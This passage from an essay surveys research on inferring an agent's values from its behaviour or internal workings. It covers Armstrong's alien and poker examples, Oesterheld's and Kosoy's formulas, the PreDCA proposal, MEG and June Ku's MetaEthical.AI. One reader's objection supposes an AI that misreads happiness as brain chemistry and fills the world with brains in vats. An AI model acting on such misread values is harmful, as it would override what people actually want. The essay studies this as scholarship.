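She finds plenty of support for this. Some humans calmly write that strong emotion is authentic, which she takes as an accidental admission of the truth in an insincere moment. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and go out of their way to serve them. Since the service fits the praise, she considers the mockery hypocrisy, perhaps a way for humans to bond. She knows that public, emotional speech is full of contradictions and has several theories to explain them, but she thinks the contradictions in private, calm speech are worse.

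### Why correction fails

The alien's hosts would naturally try to correct her by taking her aside and explaining, but she has learned to discount exactly this kind of speech. She may even agree politely, since she thinks a calm private statement commits nobody to anything, and her hosts may not realise for a long time that she hasn't changed her mind. They also have trouble reading her, because an alien who means well and believes what people say in public may look just like one who is being whimsical and believes what they say in private.

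Suppose they work this out and correct her in public, with feeling. Other people will be passionately saying the opposite in public, and she has no reason to prefer one side. The correction will also seem strained, because it was planned calmly and in private. She therefore refines her theory to say that public displays of privately formed opinions are insincere. Armstrong remarks that this refinement is true, or about as true as the corresponding claim about private speech, yet learning this fact about humans has made her harder to correct.

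The humans' explanations will be poor, because people understand their own theory of mind badly and notice much of it only when they meet somebody who lacks it. This is one reason anthropologists live among the people they study and don't rely on questions alone. If the alien only watches from a distance, she is even worse off, because people mostly talk about their deeper preferences in the settings she ignores.

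### Strong and weak unlearnability

Armstrong separates two versions of the claim. The strong version is that Alice could not learn an alien theory of mind even with infinite time and perfect rationality. The weak version is that a clever and motivated Alice with plenty of data could not learn it in a reasonable time.

The strong version follows from the theorem if learning means starting with no assumptions, but then it applies to humans as much as to aliens. One reader concluded that if a full physical model of a brain doesn't reveal its owner's preferences, a human theory of mind is unlearnable too. Armstrong would have to agree, since he holds that even the complete structure of a brain doesn't determine its owner's preferences without some further assumption.

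Only the weak version would distinguish aliens from people, and it is a matter of degree. Armstrong says that missing a few unimportant details wouldn't matter. One commenter proposes first measuring how well a person reads a close friend, then a stranger from another culture and generation, then a whole population making a decision, and treating the results as an upper limit on how well anyone could hope to read aliens. Another suggests that a very simple alien, comparable to a flatworm, might be fairly easy to read. A third offers humpback whales as evidence for the weak version, because decades of study haven't revealed what their songs mean. However, it may be easier to work out what a creature wants than what its songs mean.

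### Replies on the alien's behalf

Some readers first questioned the alien's confidence. If a theory of mind were really unlearnable, they would expect her to be too uncertain to act. Armstrong replies that her predictions of human behaviour may be excellent, perhaps better than our own, and that good predictions normally entitle an observer to confidence. This is true, but an alien who knew the theorem would also know that good predictions don't settle what people want. She could treat both readings as possible and avoid anything that would be terrible under either. This caution would prevent much of the harm, though it wouldn't teach her which reading was true.

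Other readers suggest that the alien check what people say against the facts. One proposes finding something that people have a motive to lie about and seeing whether their public or private statements about it are more often true, as an experimental psychologist might. Armstrong replies that psychologists begin with the same theory of mind as everyone else. The alien would indeed have to know what people want in order to know when they have a motive to lie. But she could run the test on many facts without guessing at motives, and a consistent result ought to worry her. It wouldn't refute her, because people might tell the truth in private about where they were last night and still lie in private about what they want.

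A more radical proposal is to ignore speech. Every civilisation has to gather energy, whether by hunting, farming or collecting starlight, and energy is scarce, so what creatures use it for should reveal their preferences. Humans buy energy and much else with money, so an alien could study prices, or simply trade. Armstrong objects that a very intelligent observer would see countless profitable deals that humans ignore and would conclude that humans don't want to be rich. The observer could test this by pointing out a deal and seeing whether they take it, which works if the deal is easy to grasp. But some deals would be profitable only for somebody with superhuman skill at following them up, and a person may turn down a good offer for a better one and then forget about both.

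One participant accepts the conclusion that most people care more about fitting in than about wealth. Armstrong answers that people also miss many easy ways of fitting in, so they aren't expert conformists either. An alien would learn a good deal from trade about what people choose when they understand their options, but not which options they had understood. In Armstrong's story, she already cites behaviour to support her mistake.

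Labelled examples look more promising. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* expects that an alien could learn what humans mean by "motivation" from about ten clear cases and plenty of unlabelled video, much as anyone learns what a doorknob is. He assumes the alien makes sense of the physical world roughly as we do, which he thinks is likely because we live in the same universe. He doesn't assume it has similar drives or biases. Armstrong objects that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations we place on agents.

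The commenter has the stronger argument for everyday cases, because the labels supply the interpretation, and Armstrong elsewhere counts labelled data as one way to fill the gap. A practical difficulty remains, since the alien has to believe the labels, and she won't if a human hands them to her calmly in a quiet room.

Some readers rejected the premise that calm, private speech is the sincere kind. One wrote that Armstrong should try convincing him, a fellow human, before worrying about aliens, since people also use excitement to say things they would otherwise hold back. This objection weakens Armstrong's claim that people can read people more than his claim that they might misread aliens. If humans disagree about when humans are sincere, they share less than he claims, and a machine that copied one person's assumptions would misread some of the others. Armstrong does call his contrast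 a rough approximation. Both sides also assume that sincerity varies with the setting and that people can usually tell when someone they know is sincere, so they seem to disagree about the details of a theory they share.

### How long the assumptions have to be

On the pessimistic reading of the alien story, an observer needs a long and subtle list of assumptions for each kind of mind. But Armstrong leaves open whether a few key assumptions and a lot of anthropology would be enough. He also argues that the list could be short even when the values it recovers are very complicated.

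Suppose an agent runs on a program and the observer can read the code. The observer's normative assumption is itself a short program, which searches the agent's code for

1. a component that takes a history of actions and observations and returns a number;
2. a component that takes the first component and a history, and returns an action;
3. a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by running the second component on the first.

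If the search finds all three, it returns the first component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a trivial reward, which means that the agent wants nothing. The search can't succeed on every program because, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. But it works on many programs, and the length of its code doesn't depend on how complicated their rewards are. A few hundred lines of code might recover a reward function of a million lines.

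This weakens the worry that an observer would have to write out a mind's values before recovering them. But the search assumes that the agent prefers higher numbers, so a program that looks for the lowest score would pass the same three tests, and its recovered values would be reversed. Correcting this would require a rule for determining whether the agent prefers higher or lower numbers, which should also be short.

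Armstrong says the search in this example would return the trivial reward if run on a human brain, because a brain has no such tidy parts. An alien or a machine that did have them would be easier to read than a person, using a rule that doesn't depend on human empathy. For people, he wants a more complicated rule, and since he doesn't mind what it returns for anything else, he is happy to fill it with facts about how humans work. He hasn't written this rule, but he sees no reason in advance why even it should be as complicated as human values. Such a rule could find every human's values and still return nonsense for an alien, because its designer chose to make it work only for humans.

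## The view that one definition of values fits every agent

Armstrong accepts a rule that works only on humans. Other researchers want a single definition of values that mentions no species and would apply to a person, a crow, an alien or a machine. Such a definition still needs an assumption about how values become behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld and Vanessa Kosoy both assume, roughly, that an agent's goals are simple and that it is fairly good at achieving them. This assumption is enough to rule out the degenerate pairs, and it is probably true of most minds that anyone will meet. But it would assign a systematically self-defeating mind the opposite of its real values, and it does not determine which physical objects have values.

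### Patterns on a grid

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) aims to state preference utilitarianism, the ethical view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, precisely enough to apply it to a purely physical world. Game theorists begin with a list of players and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world includes neither. Oesterheld therefore works with a cellular automaton, usually a grid of cells that each hold one of a few states and all change together by a fixed rule. This world contains only *structures*, which are patterns of states on finite sets of cells, and any structure might have preferences.

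For a structure str that exists at time step i, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that its utility function is u:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

Here u assigns a number to the whole history of the world. The prior P(u) is the plausibility of u before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a simplicity prior. The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent wanting to maximise u would choose to put str at that place and time. The denominator adds up likelihood times prior over all utility functions, so their posterior probabilities sum to 1.

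The formula matches how a careful observer might study a strange organism. Nearly everything increases disorder, so an organism may do so without wanting to. Suppose a million different patterns would increase disorder equally well. An organism that wanted disorder would then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the observed pattern, so the pattern is hardly evidence that it wants disorder. A goal written to fit this one pattern would give it a higher likelihood, but the goal's description is long and its prior is low.

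Oesterheld accepts that a physical structure has no hidden intentions for the formula to discover. He therefore equates "str wants u" with "something that wanted u chose str", because only the latter describes a process that could have produced the data. But the second statement can be true without the first. For example, a farmer who wanted wool would choose sheep, but it doesn't follow that sheep want wool.

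He also leaves the likelihood and the prior partly open. The likelihood requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which decision theorists do not have, and no computer can calculate the simplicity prior exactly. So nobody can apply the definition as it stands, even to a simulated automaton.

### Kosoy's score

Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She replaces Oesterheld's "approximately rational agent" with a comparison between what the agent does and what random policies would do. For an agent G and a utility function U, she measures goal-directedness by

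g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as G does).

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, g is 10. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the same measure in terms of losses, where lower is better, so the inequality there points the other way. The probability that G has utility function U is then proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as G does),

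where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. A candidate scores higher the simpler it is, and the fewer random policies do as well by it as the agent does.

Suppose a creature takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket of fruit and vegetables. With invented but consistent numbers, the candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate goal | Complexity in bits | Random policies that do at least as well | Score |
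|---|---|---|---|
| Take red things | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 64 |
| Take an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order | 12 | 1 in 16,384 | 4 |
| Do exactly what I did | 40 | about 1 in 2⁴⁰ | about 1 |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | all | 1 |
| Avoid red things | 5 | all | 1/32 |

The detailed shopping list is harder to satisfy by accident than "take red things", which multiplies its score by 16. But its description is 8 bits longer, which divides its score by 256. "Take red things" is therefore 16 times as probable.

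The goal "do exactly what I did" always fits perfectly, so it is the most serious problem for a method of this kind. It scores about 1 because Kosoy uses a simplicity prior to draw the random policies too. A policy whose shortest program is 40 bits long turns up about once in 2⁴⁰ draws, so fitting it perfectly raises the score by a factor of about 2⁴⁰. The goal of following that policy also takes about 40 bits to describe, which lowers the score by almost the same factor.

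One reader noticed that the scores depend heavily on how the random policies are drawn. If they instead chose each action by tossing a coin, any particular policy covering 100 two-way choices would turn up once in 2¹⁰⁰ draws. If the same 40-bit program produced those choices, the goal "do exactly what I did" would score 2⁶⁰, more than any sensible goal in the table.

Simplicity alone does not exclude the degenerate pairs, but Kosoy's score also rewards beating chance. The greedy and indifferent readings score near 1, and the anti-greedy one scores far below it. A goal scores above 1 whenever the agent serves it better than the goal's complexity would lead one to expect. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues from this that an observer can ascribe a utility function to an agent from its behaviour, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. She disagrees with them less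 than it seems, since their theorem allows any planner, whereas her formula works because she has ruled most planners out.

A commenter on the agenda pointed out that these scores have a ceiling. A general-purpose search program combined with a description of U is itself a policy, and it is only slightly longer than the description. If this policy does as well on U as the agent, a random draw will produce it about once in 2^(K(U) + c) tries, where c is the length of the search program. No score can then go much above 2^c, so a very capable agent might look hardly more goal-directed than something with no goal. Kosoy agreed that the point is important and said it is why she regards the version with unlimited computing time as a toy model. A program that searches every possible plan is short but takes extremely long to run, so she would use a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

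### From a score to an assistant

Kosoy built the score into a proposal for a safe AI called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, which she later renamed Physicalist Superimitation. The AI is supposed to find out who created it and pursue what they want, without anyone telling it their values:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which programs the physical world is running.
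2. It scores each program's agency as g(G | U) − K(U), using the utility function that fits best.
3. It keeps the *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.
4. It decides which precursors are its users, and discards any hypothesis in which some precursor looks malign.
5. It combines the users' utility functions and acts on the result.

The utility functions are those the users had before the AI started, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating them afterwards.

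The formula in step 2 applies to every agent, but step 4 requires facts about humans. The programmer is a precursor, but so is a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable, and so perhaps is a distant civilisation that could have invaded and chose not to. To identify the human, Kosoy suggests choosing the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI, checking that the precursor's g lies in the human range, and adding a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience. She has no concrete plan for this classifier because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. Still, recognising a human is much easier than listing all the ways humans fail to get what they want, which Armstrong's approach seems to require.

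One reader doubts that the score would identify the right values even in an ordinary human. Happiness could be defined by certain chemicals in the brain, or as what people would count as happiness if they were wiser, which would exclude being a brain kept blissful in a vat. A typical person's behaviour promotes both kinds of happiness about equally well, and the chemical definition is probably simpler, so it would score higher. An AI that acted on it might fill the world with brains in vats. The objection assumes that people's present behaviour hardly distinguishes the two definitions. That is questionable, because the formula covers the whole policy, and many people would refuse the vat if offered it.

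### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, to measure how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising a given utility function predicts what the system does. This differs slightly from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to find the goal from the behaviour.

To turn U into predictions, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that an agent could have at U. At each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the success itself. In the standard setting of reinforcement learning these policies have the Boltzmann form, with a different sensitivity β for each level. For a single decision with n options, the definition comes to

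MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/n)],

where P_β is the probability that the Boltzmann model assigns to the action. The last term is the score of somebody who guesses at random. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model also predicts 80 per cent, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The full range is:

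| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last two rows follow from allowing β to be negative. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MEG therefore does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could score worse-than-chance behaviour as negative, but use the unsigned measure for simplicity.

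When U is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour, which begins to resemble value extraction. The analyst names some variables that the goal might concern, such as the cheese, and leaves out the agent's own actions to exclude the goal "do exactly what I did". If the actions were included, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. The score may be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out the variable that matters.

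An experiment in a grid world called CliffWorld shows how this search can go wrong. The agent had to reach a goal region next to a cliff while wind pushed it about. When the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the task got easier and the measured goal-directedness towards the true reward fell, because success became weaker evidence of trying. But the search over unknown utility functions still returned high scores. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well, even if the agent would have accepted any square in the region.

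MEG also does not reliably distinguish means from ends, which limits its use for finding out what an agent values for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through intermediate variables, it appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. They consider this useful, because an observer can then find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant future.

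The method also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, which may be impossible for an alien or a wild animal. The calculation may be infeasible in large environments, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings.

### Minds that defeat themselves

Suppose the creature that took the red fruit hates red things, but a defect makes it take them every time. Its real goal, "avoid red things", scores 1/32. The opposite goal scores 64, so Kosoy's formula makes the wrong answer 2,048 times as probable as the right one. Each further piece of red fruit it takes makes the error worse, because the behaviour looks less like an accident. Oesterheld's definition has the same weakness, since an approximately rational agent that hated red things would not choose to build a creature that collects them.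 MEG gives both goals the same score, and its signed version would count the creature as pursuing the wrong one.

This creature is another contrary chooser, and the definitions rest on the reasonable assumption that its ordinary twin is much more common. The assumption matters more for minds that are self-defeating in one part of life. A gambler who loses money every night does worse than chance at keeping money but very well at being in a casino, so a simple score would imply that the gambler wants to be in the casino.

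Kosoy's partial answer is that people often change a habit when they learn it is irrational, which she takes as a sign that the habit was not a basic fact about their preferences. A policy includes what the gambler would do after learning the odds or hearing about a treatment that works. If the gambler would then stop, the full policy contains evidence that the gambler wants to keep the money. This helps with mistakes that information can correct, but not with failings that persist whatever the agent learns.

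She also says her approach doesn't assume people are perfect agents, since g can be finite. When it is, she suspects the utility function becomes "somewhat ambiguous", and that an AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or with some risk-averse method. This is a fair reply about clumsy agents, whose behaviour supports several similar goals about equally well. It doesn't help with the gambler or the creature that hates red, because in those cases the score strongly favours the wrong goal.

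### The theorems Kosoy hoped for

Kosoy called her formula for inferring utility functions a best guess after a short time thinking, and said she would trust it more if it satisfied some non-trivial theorems. She wanted one theorem to show that if an agent has a high g, the long-run behaviour of its utility function can be inferred almost unambiguously. She wanted another to show that if a helper with some advantage, such as better senses, infers the agent's utility function and pursues it, the agent ends up better off in the long run than it could have been on its own.

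Nobody appears to have proved either theorem since. The 2023 agenda included a conjecture similar to the one about ambiguity, concerning how far an agent's policy determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could slightly change the utility function in situations far from anything the agent does. In Go, for example, making some bizarre losing position worth −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". One can pick an action that the agent never chooses and set the utility of everything that follows it to zero, and the agent's policy will still be optimal.

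She proposed repairs. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, another reader constructed two utility functions that have the same optimal policy but do not match, even when compared only near a particular history. The example relies on a very simple policy. The reader suspects that the problem remains for more complicated policies but has no concrete case.

These counterexamples are less serious than the self-defeating mind because they don't reverse anybody's values. But they matter for the helper in Kosoy's other theorem, because a powerful helper would often do things its user never could, and the user's own behaviour may be weak evidence of how much the user would like the results.

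### Finding the agents

So far the observer has known which thing to study. The essayist niplav (2023) asks which physical structures have preferences and where in those structures the preferences are. If behaviour is the only test, every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium has satisfied them. A stricter test might still count evolution, which is somewhat agent-like, as having preferences, but niplav doubts that this would oblige anyone to spend resources copying and storing DNA.

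Oesterheld adds up the welfare of all structures at all times. His approach relies on meaningless structures getting a high probability only for a constant utility function, which makes no difference to any decision. They may instead get a high probability for some other function. Consider a blank patch of 1,000 cells, each of which could be on or off. A chooser with no preferences who picks at random has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of picking the blank patch. A chooser who wanted blankness would pick it almost every time, and "as many blank cells as possible" is a short description. On these assumptions, the formula assigns empty space a preference for being empty. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

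Kosoy's simplicity-weighted random policies handle this case better, because doing nothing is a very common policy. But she must first decide which programs the physical world is running. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does this by comparing how the world would look if the program had different outputs. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a certain program output 1, and with probability 0.2 if it output 0. By this method, the probability that the world is running the program is at least the difference, 0.7. The method sets no upper limit, because a closer look might always reveal some tiny feature that depends on the program. It can therefore show that an agent is present, but not that one is absent.

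*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. In a test with a triangle moving among four balloons, the device explanation was overwhelmingly more probable when the triangle ran in circles. The odds favored the agent explanation by about 900 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon. The test considered only the four balloons as goals, so it would mistake an agent that enjoyed running in circles for a device. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the paper places a thermostat on the borderline, since "keep the room warm" and "if it is cold, start heating" are about equally simple.

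*Agency from a causal perspective* looks for adaptation instead. Its example is Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If somebody replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he would water it less, which suggests that his watering serves a goal. Applying the test requires deciding in advance which parts of the world count as policies. One reader asked whether a spinal reflex would count.

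*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines agency relative to a chosen theory of rationality and a set of cognitive parameters. A system is an "as-if agent" with respect to them if its effects on its surroundings are roughly rational decisions under that theory with those parameters. Under an ordinary theory of rationality, a creature that hates red fruit but always takes it is an as-if agent that loves red fruit. It counts as an agent with its own values only under a theory that accounts for its particular defect, and somebody would have to supply such a theory for each kind of mind that needs one.

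## The view that values can be read from a mind's internal workings

Kosoy's score is based on what an agent does, so it gives the wrong result for a mind that reliably defeats its own goals. An observer who could examine that mind's internal workings might do better by finding the part that holds its goals. The idea that preferences are mental states is old. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes economists of the 1930s who dropped measurable pleasure from their theory but still treated preferences as real mental evaluations, not as descriptions fitted to behaviour afterwards.

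Examining a mind's internal workings provides evidence that behaviour doesn't, but the observer still needs a rule for deciding which part counts as valuing. The available rules either require a far more complete model of a brain than anyone has, or rely on parts that only some minds have.

### Four poker programs

Armstrong returns to Alice, who holds four tens and doesn't know whether Bob has the one pair of cards that beats her. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, he replaces her with a short program that estimates her chance of winning as

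P = a × h₁(her cards, the board) + (1 − a) × h₂(Bob's behaviour)

and calls if P is above 0.5. Here h₁ is her chance of beating a random hand, h₂ judges her chances from how Bob is acting, and a sets how much weight each gets. A second version reverses the inequality and calls if P is below 0.5. Suppose h₁ comes to 0.95 and h₂ to 0.2 (these numbers are invented):

| Rule for calling | a | P | Action | Natural reading |
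|---|---|---|---|---|
| P above 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | Calls | Wants to win and expects to |
| P above 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Folds | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| P below 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | Folds | Wants to lose but expects to win |
| P below 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Calls | Wants to lose and expects to |

The first and last programs both call, so watching the table doesn't show which one is trying to win, but reading the code apparently does.

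These two would act differently when playing other hands, since the first ignores Bob and the last ignores her cards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about agents that act the same in every situation, so these two aren't an example of it. But even agents that always act the same can use different internal models, and the theorem doesn't cover an observer who can inspect those models.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* also lists two indirect ways to infer a person's models. One is to look for regret and surprise, which suggest that events didn't match what the person's model predicted. The other is to trust what people say in certain settings. Both rely on behaviour, so they can't tell perfect twins apart. The first also requires someone to decide beforehand what regret looks like, which is already hard for an octopus.

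### What a variable stands for

The last column of the table depends on what h₁ and h₂ mean, and Armstrong warns readers about his suggestive descriptions of them. The meaning of h₁ is hardly in doubt, because it rises with the quality of Alice's hand. But the code shows only that h₂ changes with how confident Bob seems. If Alice considers Bob an expert bluffer, the number that seemed to mean "Bob has a strong hand" may mean that he has a weak one, and the program in the second row would then be folding in order to lose.

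More evidence about h₂ could settle this. If h₂ moved in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, or rose when Alice's cards improved, it would be reasonable to treat it as an estimate of her chances.

Armstrong's second example is Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which card it refers to. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin". Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words, and she guesses wrong because "New York" is the closest word to "aquatic" on that map. The map also gets worse with every round. Alice could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob or trying to lose with a good one. Armstrong thinks the first reading might be justified if the map were part of a larger model of Bob that she used whenever she saw him or thought about him. He suggests that brain scans could provide some of this evidence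 for people.

This way of finding meanings doesn't obviously depend on the subject being human. Armstrong argues that if a mind's internal structure is rich enough and the mind copes well with the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols will make sense. An observer could look for the part of a crow's brain that responds to hawks without assuming that crows think like people, though it is harder to find the part that judges hawks to be bad.

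### Parts labelled better or worse

Each labelled mental model that Armstrong counts as a preference compares two situations that differ in one respect. He calls this comparison a partial preference. Examples in *Simple and composite partial preferences* include "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". In *Toy model piece #1*, each partial preference represents a single mental model, such as one in which a higher income is better.

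This has proved difficult to define exactly. Armstrong first divided each model into foreground variables, which differ between the two situations, and background variables, which stay the same. Preferring chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin would then mean preferring one of two worlds that are otherwise identical. *Toy model piece #4* later lists this definition as a failed attempt.

People aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment, so Armstrong would bring them out with brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. He would then weight the answers, resolve conflicts among them and combine them into one utility function.

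The definition is a normative assumption. Armstrong says that we choose to count these labelled models as preferences and that nothing about the universe requires this. He must also reject some versions of functionalism (the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role), because on his definition two minds could behave identically and still have different preferences.

*Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent, which covers only its policy, from knowledge of its internal workings. The most informative internal knowledge includes labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences" for the agent's modules. A commenter on the essay doubted that these labels necessarily exist, suggesting that preferences might be a function of many internal quantities and that this function might exist only in observers' minds.

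The definition would cover any mind that imagines alternatives and ranks them, but it leaves out simpler creatures. Armstrong gives the example of baby turtles, which crawl towards light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. Artificial lighting now leads them the wrong way. He treats such instinct-driven animals as having no preferences, since they have no use for a model of alternatives. On his view, a misled turtle isn't failing to get something it wants, so anyone who thinks it wants to reach the sea needs a different definition.

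### A chess program with its signs reversed

One of Armstrong's readers compared two chess programs to test how much a program's internal workings can reveal about its values. One scores winning positions high and searches for the highest score, while the other scores them low and searches for the lowest. Both play the same chess, but the second program's scores make it look like a program that values losing and always fails to lose.

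The twin could run on a computer that stores plus and minus signs in reverse, so that the electrical pattern for +5 on an ordinary machine stands for −5 on this one. The two reversals would then cancel, and the electrical activity in both machines would be exactly the same.

The example works under two minor conditions. The programs may add and compare scores but not multiply them together, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. The unusual machine must also find the lowest score with the same circuit that an ordinary machine uses to find the highest. Inspecting the hardware then could not reveal whether the machine values winning or losing, because the sign flip that hides this from someone observing its behaviour also hides it from someone examining its wires.

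Armstrong replied that concerns like this are why one has to work out what a mind's symbols refer to. Doing so would show that a certain number tracks winning, but not that the machine regards winning as good. The rule that a machine values whatever its search steers towards fills this gap and gives the sensible answer for both chess programs, but it is a normative assumption. It also has to be applied to the right component. If a creature's evaluations are sound but a crossed wire reverses its movements, the observer must infer its values from the evaluations rather than the movements.

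The reader preferred another solution, that misery is bad in itself and animals avoid it for that reason. A system that rolls down a real mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs an upside-down copy of it, even though the two are about equally complex on paper. Good and bad experiences might differ physically in a similar way. The reader admitted having no explanation of why evolution would match what feels bad with what animals avoid. Even if the idea is right, it doesn't help with a machine that feels nothing.

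### June Ku's definition, step by step

In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku attempts to specify every step in deriving a person's values from their brain, precisely enough to write the procedure as a computer program. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the method. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete model of the brains, so nobody could run the program. In the discussion under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart*, Ku explains that a real AI would make its best guess from "human-related data" and that the definition specifies what that guess should approximate.

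The method's input is a causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Such a model describes which events cause which others, and therefore what would happen if something changed. An artificial neural network is the easiest to model, because its engineers have a complete record of its connections and can run it on any input. An octopus brain would need the same kind of model as a human one, but somebody would have to decide where the brain ends, because most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

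**The decision algorithm** describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of physical states. It must mirror the brain's causal structure. Suppose a certain brain state corresponds to believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry, and the algorithm's next step is to pick up an umbrella. The brain's physics must then lead from that state to one that corresponds to picking up an umbrella. Among the algorithms that pass this test, Ku favours those that compress the brain's causal behaviour well, have coherent beliefs, pursue their goals effectively and explain as much as possible.

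Two of these criteria apply the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should read the subject as largely reasonable. They rule out the interpretation that the chess program loves losing, but they also count against the correct description of a creature that really does defeat itself. Ku's method still has an advantage over a score based only on behaviour, because the algorithm must also match what happens between input and output. For the creature with the crossed wire, a dislike of red fruit plus a faulty connection would match its brain more closely, while a love of red fruit would make it more rational, so the answer depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

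None of the criteria mentions human anatomy, so the step could be applied to an octopus or a neural network. But if an octopus's arms make many of their own decisions, several small algorithms might fit it better than one. And because the method picks whichever algorithm fits best, it could attribute preferences to a network even when that fit is poor.

The assignment of meaning starts from sense data, which refer to their own occurrence. More complex concepts get their meaning from logical and causal combinations of these. An octopus can taste with its suckers, so its basic concepts would presumably differ from ours, but the same rule could still apply. For a network trained only on text, the sense data would be pieces of text, and its concepts of dogs and rain would have to get their meaning through whatever causes people to write about them. One reader of Ku's work worried that when a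 person's model doesn't match the real world, the thing that best fits the structure of a concept may not be what the person wanted to refer to. This risk seems greater for a mind whose concepts nobody else shares.

The rational utility function is the one the brain's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of its values. These are higher-order decisions, about what to value or how to decide. Ku's method simulates every possible continuation of the agent and combines their utility functions, giving more weight to continuations that are likely, that better satisfy the agent's own criteria for deciding, and that remain recognisably the same agent.

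A commenter asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a value, since what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the agent's higher-order criteria. This definition works for a person who has such criteria, but an octopus may have none, and then nothing would distinguish an improvement in its values from a distortion. For a neural network, the definition would seem to count most further training as distortion, because the changes come from engineers' choices rather than from satisfying the network's own criteria.

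Ku's method is general in form, but Ku mostly doesn't believe in norms universal to all agents, and expects human values to overlap because people share an evolutionary history. Several proposals start from that history.

### Seven circuits that mammals share

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) informally divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. A machine that learns values by watching people must start with a rough idea of what to look for. Sarma and Hay suggest starting it with mammalian values, so that it needs fewer examples and makes fewer dangerous mistakes while learning.

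They take their account of that part from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to mammals:

| System | Typical behaviour | Brain areas or chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring, looking for food | Dopamine system, including the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Attacking a particular threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
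| Fear | Freezing, then fleeing | Central amygdala, parts of the hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| Lust | Courtship and mating | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| Care | Looking after offspring | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| Panic and grief | Distress at separation | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Play-fighting, bonding | Midline thalamus, less clearly located |

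The table supports their claim that people and other mammals share the foundations of emotion, but the brain areas it lists are a poor guide to what an individual wants. The hypothalamus appears in four rows and the periaqueductal gray in three, so activity in either area could accompany very different drives. Even an observer who knew that a dog was seeking something wouldn't know from that what it was seeking.

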